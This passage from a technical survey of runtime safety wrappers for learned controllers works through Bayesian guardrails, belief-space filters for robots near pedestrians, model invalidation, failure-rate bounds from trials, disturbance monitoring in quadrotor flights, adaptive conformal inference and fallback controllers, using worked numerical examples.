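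Suppose the engineer allows four values for the vehicle's disturbance, d = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with equal prior probabilities of 0.25. For δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.0125, say 0.012. If the data give the four values probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, all four are above α and count as plausible, so the trigger has to be 1 m to cover d = 3. If later readings reduce the probability of d = 3 to 0.01, that value is below α and no longer counts, and the trigger falls to 0.67 m.

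The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior probability. If the real d is 2.4, which is not on the list, the posterior settles on the closest value, d = 2, after enough independent readings. The trigger then falls to 0.67 m and the vehicle hits the ground at 0.73 m/s. A finer list would reduce the error but also lower the prior probability of each value, which requires a smaller α. A normal prior gives every exact value of d probability zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

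The guardrails were tested on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, so a guarantee at δ = 5% needed α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate α, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior. With large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

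Bengio and colleagues include excessive caution and the cost of computing posteriors among the open problems. They also hope to avoid needing a single hypothesis that correctly describes the whole world. The method currently protects against trusting the wrong hypothesis among those it considers, but not against leaving out the right one.

### Belief-space filters for robots among people

A robot that shares a road with people can learn about them while it decides what to do. A standard reachability filter ignores this and assumes that a person may make any physically possible move at any time. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead computes safety over the physical state and the robot's beliefs together, so the filter can account for the robot knowing more a second later.

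Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the rule that connects belief to safety. Let b(θ) be the robot's current probability that the person is of type θ, and U_θ the set of moves available to that type. The filter guards against every move in

$$\widehat U=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\varepsilon_\theta}U_\theta.$$

This is a worst-case design over a set that shrinks and grows with the posterior. In Hu's simulated example, a car approaches someone who is either a pedestrian, moving across the road at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 m/s. When the probability of a Segway falls below the threshold of 0.2, the filter no longer accounts for Segway speeds.

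If the filter is computed exactly, the car is safe as long as every move the person makes is in the inferred set. Hu calls this condition the Inference Hypothesis. It fails if the car has ruled out the person's real type, perhaps because its belief lags behind the person's behaviour. The filter also has to track 18 variables, so a neural network can only approximate the safe set.

Over 1,000 simulated encounters with a person trained to cause collisions, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. A filter that used only physical states kept the car safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%. In theory, the physical filter makes the weaker assumption about people. Its lower safety rate may come from errors in the neural network or from starting positions outside the filter's safe set, so it doesn't show that assuming less is more dangerous. The simulated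 person also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform.

Hu then certifies the neural filter by simulation. Of 20,000 runs from random starting points in the learned safe set, 438 were unsafe, which certifies a safety level of 97.34% with very high confidence. The robot's inference failed in 475 runs, and 338 of those were unsafe. When inference worked, about 0.5% of runs were unsafe.

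Given that difference, it may help to check in advance whether inference is likely to work. Hu trained a classifier to predict this and used the filter only from starting points where the classifier predicted success. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting points. From the rest, 107 of 20,000 runs were unsafe, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. In 101 of the unsafe runs, inference failed even though the classifier had predicted success.

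The certified level is a probability over simulated runs against one fixed opponent, not a worst case over everything a person might do. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, but the theorem doesn't cover them. It also assumes that the robot's actions don't change the distribution of encounters. For starting states that the classifier rejects, Hu suggests handing control to a human driver or a more conservative filter.

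## Testing the model before and during operation, and falling back

Hu's filter failed mostly when the robot's inference failed, and the other designs also depend on a model that may be wrong. Engineers can test the model against data before the machine goes into service, and the wrapper can keep testing it during operation. If the model fails during operation, something else has to take control.

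### Can any model in the set explain the data?

Model invalidation tests whether some plant in the model set, under some permitted disturbance, could have produced the measurements. If none could, the data contradict the model set. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, used this test to connect robust control with system identification. Robust control allows for errors in the plant model as well as noise, whereas the most popular identification methods attributed all uncertainty to noise.

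In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) formally define a model as unfalsified by the data if some choice of its parameters and permitted disturbances reproduces every measurement exactly. Least squares is more lenient because it accepts the best available fit, however large the remaining errors.

Suppose three readings of the descending vehicle's disturbance d are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 m/s², each accurate to within 0.5 m/s². These readings invalidate a model in which d is constant, because the lowest requires d to be at most 0.9 and the highest requires it to be at least 1.1. A model that lets d vary between −2 and 2 m/s² is consistent with all three readings.

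The same readings also give two estimates of how large the bound should be. The optimistic estimate is the smallest bound consistent with the data, here 1.1, which gives a trigger height of 0.51 m. The pessimistic estimate is the smallest bound that covers every disturbance the data allow, here 2.1, which gives a trigger height of 0.69 m. Hühnerbein and colleagues prove that adding data can never lower the optimistic estimate, so an engineer who uses it as the model set should expect to enlarge it later. The pessimistic estimate is safer, but it covers only disturbances that could have acted during the experiment.

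A larger noise allowance makes the test easier to pass without making the model more accurate. If the engineer allows sensor errors of up to 2 m/s², even the model d = 0 is consistent with all three readings.

Data from normal operation can also hide a model error that would make the backup fail. Dullerud and Smith, in *Validation of model sets*, apply invalidation to plants under feedback, where different plants can produce the same record. Suppose the usual controller has a feedback gain of 1. The plants x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t and x_{t+1} = 2.2x_t + 2u_t then both multiply the deviation by 0.2 at each step, so a log recorded under that controller cannot show which plant the backup will face. A backup with a gain of 2 multiplies the deviation by −0.8 on the first plant, which settles, and by −1.8 on the second, which diverges.

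Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that the data contradict can be discarded. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies this idea to models of a patient's blood pressure under an anaesthetic. Discarding models leaves fewer for the safety system to account for, so it can be less restrictive. With a finite list of models, the computer checks each one against the patient's data, which becomes slow if the list is long.

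### What a run of successful trials proves

Engineers can also test the whole wrapper and count failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

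After 300 successful trials the bound is 1%. The engineer would need about 3,750 successful trials to confirm the 0.08% crash probability calculated from the normal prior for a trigger of 0.81 m. If d is constant for each vehicle, each trial has to use a different vehicle.

The bound applies only when operating conditions are like those of the trials and occur in the same proportions. Suppose three of the 300 descents took place in gusty wind. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so the trials give almost no evidence about performance in gusts. If the vehicle moves to a gusty site, the 1% bound no longer applies. Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but they bound only the failure rate in the simulator.

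### Checking the disturbance bound in flight

Tests before operation cannot cover every condition, so a wrapper needs a way to respond when the model stops matching the plant. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a wrapper that can do this for a small four-rotor helicopter and flew the helicopter with it.

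The model consists of known equations plus an unknown disturbance d(x) that depends on the state. A Gaussian process learns d(x) from the differences between measured and predicted accelerations. At each point on a grid of states, the wrapper uses the 95% credible interval for d(x) as the disturbance bound. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then assumes the worst disturbance within this Bayesian bound and computes the safety value V(x), which is positive inside the safe set, and the backup command for each state.

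Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and the bound may become wrong in the meantime. At every moment, the wrapper therefore also computes

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x)\ \text{lies within its bound} \mid \text{all data so far}\big).$$

The wrapper passes the learned controller's command only if V(x) is positive and λ(x) is above a threshold. Otherwise it applies the backup command until both conditions hold again.

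Right after the wrapper computes a new bound, λ is 0.95 everywhere. Suppose the bound at some state is ±2 m/s², and new readings move the estimate of d there from 0 to 1 m/s² without changing its uncertainty. Then λ falls to 0.83, and a wrapper with a threshold of 0.9 would take over even though the best estimate of d is only half the bound.

Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger test, which uses the fact that the bound doesn't have to be right everywhere. A plant inside a contour on which V equals some number α ≥ 0 has to cross that contour before it can fail. If the bound is correct at every state on the contour, the backup can always stop V from falling there and so keep the plant inside. The test would override the learned controller when the posterior probability that such a contour exists between the plant and the edge of the safe set becomes too low. This would give a lower bound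 on the probability of staying safe for all time.

Computing that probability requires the joint distribution of d at many points along many contours. Available numerical methods could handle about 25 points in total, or 25 per contour in a simplified version. In their flight experiments, Fisac and colleagues therefore ran only the local test, which uses λ at the current state.

The local test guarantees that, with probability at least λ(x), the backup will keep V from falling at the current state. It doesn't guarantee that the bound will hold at later states or that the vehicle will stay safe for the whole flight. The probability also depends on the Gaussian process describing d well. Between updates of the safe set, the wrapper keeps the kernel fixed, so surprising readings cannot widen the error bars.

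### The three flights

The helicopter had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while a learning algorithm adjusted the controller for its vertical motion. In the first flight, the algorithm started with all its parameters at zero, so it initially let the vehicle fall. The wrapper, which was designed for disturbances of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor.

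For a while, control switched rapidly between the learned controller and the backup near the edge of the safe set. This slowed the learning, because data collected under the backup provide little information about how the learned controller would have performed. At about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The wrapper did not update or check its bound during this flight, so the flight tested only the basic override.

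The second flight used the full method. The vehicle began with the same bound of 1.5 m/s². The wrapper computed a new bound after 10 seconds of data and began using it at about 12 seconds. With so little data, the posterior was overconfident, so the new bound was too narrow and the safe set too large. Readings of d soon came close to the edge of the bound repeatedly, λ fell below the threshold, and the wrapper overrode the controller to keep the vehicle away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the wrapper computed a safe set between the first two in size, and the confidence test caused no further overrides.

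For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter helicopter, more sensitive to wind, and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered the model's normal errors. At about 45 seconds they started a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards. Holding position against the wind took some of the control effort the vehicle needed for vertical flight, and the resulting disturbance was stronger closer to the ground.

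When flown without the confidence test, the helicopter struck the ground repeatedly, although the wrapper was still enforcing its safe set. With the test, the wrapper detected the mismatch, overrode the learned controller and kept the helicopter out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. When the planned path led down into the wind a second time, the wrapper turned the helicopter back again.

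This is direct evidence that a worst-case guarantee can fail on a real machine and that a monitor can prevent the damage. But the comparison involves one vehicle and one fan, and the fan's position helped because the disturbance grew as the vehicle descended. The warning therefore came while the vehicle still had room to climb back into air where the wrapper's model was right.

Fisac and colleagues derive a minimum length for such a warning. Suppose the bound is the same everywhere and d depends only on height. If d is now 2 m/s² inside its bound and changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre, and the vehicle moves at no more than 2 m/s, the bound will hold for at least another 0.5 seconds. If d can jump, there is no guaranteed minimum.

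### How long detection takes

In the descending-vehicle example, d does jump. The vehicle is descending at 2 m/s when it enters a region at a height of 1 m where d changes from 0 to 2.5 m/s². It measures d every 0.05 seconds, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.5 m/s². It needs 0.80 m to stop, so the wrapper has 0.1 seconds, or two readings, to react.

A simple monitor averages n readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the model's claimed bound D by too much. For a false-alarm rate of at most 0.001 per test when d equals D, the average must exceed the bound by 3.09 standard errors. To detect the real disturbance with 96% probability, the real excess d − D must be another 1.75 standard errors larger. The number of readings needed is therefore

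$$n = \left(\frac{(3.09+1.75)\times 0.5}{d-D}\right)^2.$$

The narrow posterior from the section on wrong priors put an upper bound of 0.08 on d, so the excess is 2.42 and the monitor needs only one reading. For a model set that allows d up to 2, the excess is 0.5, and the monitor needs 24 readings, or 1.2 seconds. The table assumes that the wrapper applies full thrust at the alarm or at its trigger height, whichever comes first.

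| Claimed upper bound on d | Trigger height | Readings needed | Time to alarm | Impact speed without monitor | Impact speed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.41 m | 1 | 0.05 s | 1.40 m/s | stops in time |
| 1.0 | 0.50 m | 3 | 0.15 s | 1.22 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 1.5 | 0.57 m | 6 | 0.30 s | 1.07 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
| 2.0 | 0.67 m | 24 | 1.2 s | 0.82 m/s | 0.82 m/s |

The monitor saves the vehicle with the worst model but doesn't help the one with the best. With a bound of 2, the vehicle brakes at 0.67 m and hits the ground about 0.64 seconds after entering the region, when the monitor has only 12 readings. Slight excursions from a wide model set are the hardest to catch in time, because halving the excess quadruples the number of readings needed. But they also do less damage. With d = 2.25, the monitor would need 94 readings, and the vehicle would land at 0.58 m/s.

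This does not justify using a narrow model. If d below 1 m were 0.9 instead of 2.5, the monitor would need nine readings to contradict the bound of 0.08, and the vehicle would land at 0.82 m/s. With any of the three wider bounds, the vehicle would stop without a monitor.

The calculation also overstates the monitor's performance, because it assumes that the averaging starts exactly when the vehicle enters the region. In practice, the time of the change is unknown. A long averaging window mixes in readings from before the change, and a short one can miss a small excess.

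Lowering the false-alarm rate delays detection. If the monitor tests after every reading and d is exactly at the claimed bound, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Reducing the rate to one in a million raises the number of readings needed for detection from 24 to 43 for the bound of 2, and from one to two for the bound of 0.08. With the bound of 0.08, the second reading arrives just as the vehicle passes 0.80 m.

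A monitor can react sooner if it doesn't wait for proof that the bound is wrong. The test of Fisac and colleagues, for example, takes over as soon as confidence in the bound drops too low. Suppose a wrapper estimates d from its latest reading alone, with a flat prior, and takes over unless d is below 2 with at least 90% probability. It then intervenes at any reading above 1.36. If d is 2.5, it intervenes at the first reading with 99% probability, early enough to stop. But if d is 1, well inside the bound, it also intervenes at 24% of readings. Using earlier readings as well would reduce these false interventions but delay detection after a sudden change.

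The same conflict affects the Gaussian process. If it treats d as a fixed function of the state, it averages old and new readings from the same place after conditions change. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input when conditions change slowly, so that older readings count for less. The engineer then has to choose how quickly to discount them.

### Adjusting the margin to observed errors

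A wrapper can also set its safety margin from its own prediction errors. Conformal prediction does this by using, say, the 90th percentile of the model's errors so far as the margin for the next prediction. This margin is large enough with at least 90% probability if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from a moving machine are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before.

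Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, deals with this by changing the percentile after every prediction. Let α be the target rate of misses and a_t the rate the wrapper currently uses, so that its margin is the (1 − a_t) quantile of past errors. The update is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where err_t is 1 if the last prediction missed by more than the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. Each miss lowers a_t and widens the margin, while each success narrows it slightly. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

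$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}.$$

When a_t falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss, so a_t never falls far below zero. The last term therefore adds less and less to the miss rate as T grows. This argument uses only arithmetic and needs no assumption about the plant or the noise, so the guarantee holds even if the model is misspecified, unlike almost every other guarantee for wrappers.

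*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to a wrapper that learns its safety value from camera images. The wrapper predicts the safety value that would follow the desired command, subtracts the conformal margin, and switches to a learned backup if the result is too low. The paper compares this wrapper with one that switches at a fixed threshold.

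In a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, the car with the fixed threshold spent an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value. The conformal wrapper, with a target miss rate of 10%, reduced this to 20. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with the conformal wrapper and 1.16 with the fixed threshold. Without any wrapper, it reached 5.92 goals but spent 287 steps in such states. In a simpler task with random speed and steering errors that were absent from the training data, the average number of violations in about 600 steps fell from 3.4 to 2.4.

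Both these counts and the theorem rely on the learned safety value, not on collisions. The theorem limits how often the learned value turns out lower than the wrapper predicted. If the learned function rates a dangerous state as safe, that error doesn't count as a miss. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft partly for this reason, and they don't claim that the backup is safe.

In other applications, sensors can't directly measure the error that the safety margin should cover. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage Guarantees* (2026) considers a wrapper whose model of the dynamics keeps adapting during operation. The error here is the difference between the real dynamics and the model, and the paper's method aims to provide coverage over several steps without direct measurements of it.

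A guarantee on the long-run miss rate also gives little protection to a machine that a single failure can destroy. Suppose the descending vehicle uses adaptive conformal inference with a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, as in the simpler driving task. After a long descent through calm air, the margin settles at d = 0.42, which one reading in five exceeds. When d jumps to 2.5 at a height of 1 m, each miss lowers a_t by 0.04, so it takes five misses, or 0.25 seconds, for a_t to reach zero and the system to switch to the backup. By then the vehicle is at 0.50 m, and it lands at 1.22 m/s even though the long-run guarantee still holds.

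Lowering the target has a drawback, because a_t then recovers more slowly after a miss. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size, one miss lowers a_t by about 0.05, and each success restores only 0.00005. A single miss can therefore leave the backup in control for roughly the next thousand steps. The target cannot be zero, because a_t would then never recover after a miss.

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) make the same trade for SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that needs a bound on the norm of an unknown function. Their algorithm needs no such bound for any function, but it allows a chosen nonzero fraction of trials to be unsafe. The limit on that fraction holds with certainty when measurements are exact and with a chosen probability when they are noisy. A laboratory that can tolerate one unsafe trial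 in twenty may prefer this to a zero-violation guarantee that depends on an unknown norm bound.

The basic update also lowers a_t by the same amount whether a miss is narrow or disastrous. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces err_t with err_t(1 + βc), where c is the severity of a safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 9 and α = 10%, the worst violation lowers a_t by 9.9 step sizes instead of 0.9. If the wrapper can always find a command that meets its safety condition, every violation is also a miss, and the long-run average severity is at most α/(1 + β), or 1%. In the paper's experiments, violations were less frequent and less severe than with the standard update, although the correction still comes only after a violation has occurred.

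### The fallback controller

All these monitors need a fallback. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system normally, a simple and thoroughly verified one serves as the backup, and a decision module switches between them. Wrappers that switch to a backup follow this pattern, but the simple controller's verification also depends on a model.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe a wrapper that learns a model of the plant's dynamics with a Gaussian process. Before passing a command, the wrapper uses this model to check whether the backup could afterwards bring the plant back into a known safe region within a fixed number of steps, with high enough probability. If not, the backup takes over. The risks allowed at each step add up to the total risk for the run, as in the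 union bound.

The proof assumes that the engineer already has a linear backup controller and a region that the plant never leaves under that controller, whatever the disturbance and sensor noise. The engineer needs a model to compute the region and the backup, which is an LQR controller, so the wrapper can learn the dynamics far from the resting point but must be given those near it. The sensor noise is also normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so it is hard to see how the assumption could hold exactly.

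If the backup controller is based on a wrong model, an unnecessary switch to it can cause an accident. In the one-variable plant with commands arriving 0.47 seconds late, the loop was stable with the LQR gain of 2.41 and unstable with the H-infinity gain of 3.10. If the learned controller behaves like the LQR gain and the backup uses the H-infinity gain, a monitor that detects the delay will correctly report that the model is wrong, but switching to the backup will destabilise a plant that was under control.

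The descending vehicle has a better backup, because full thrust is the right command for every value of d. The model affects only when the wrapper applies full thrust. In the fan experiment, the backup used a safe set computed for the wrong disturbance, but climbing was still the right response. Simple backups like these depend less on the model than a feedback gain does, but they need a safe direction to move in and enough time to get to safety. If they share sensors with the monitor, one frozen sensor can disable both.

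Handing control to a person avoids relying on the backup's model, but the person must still act in time. Fisac and colleagues note that handovers to pilots are notoriously prone to cause accidents. A person who takes half a second to respond would be too late for the vehicle at 1 m.

Normal operation also provides few tests of a backup. If the backup takes over once in 1,000 descents, 3,000 successful descents include only about three tests, too few to show that it works. Engineers therefore have to trigger it deliberately, at the edge of the safe set and with the delays, loads and weak actuators it may face in service.
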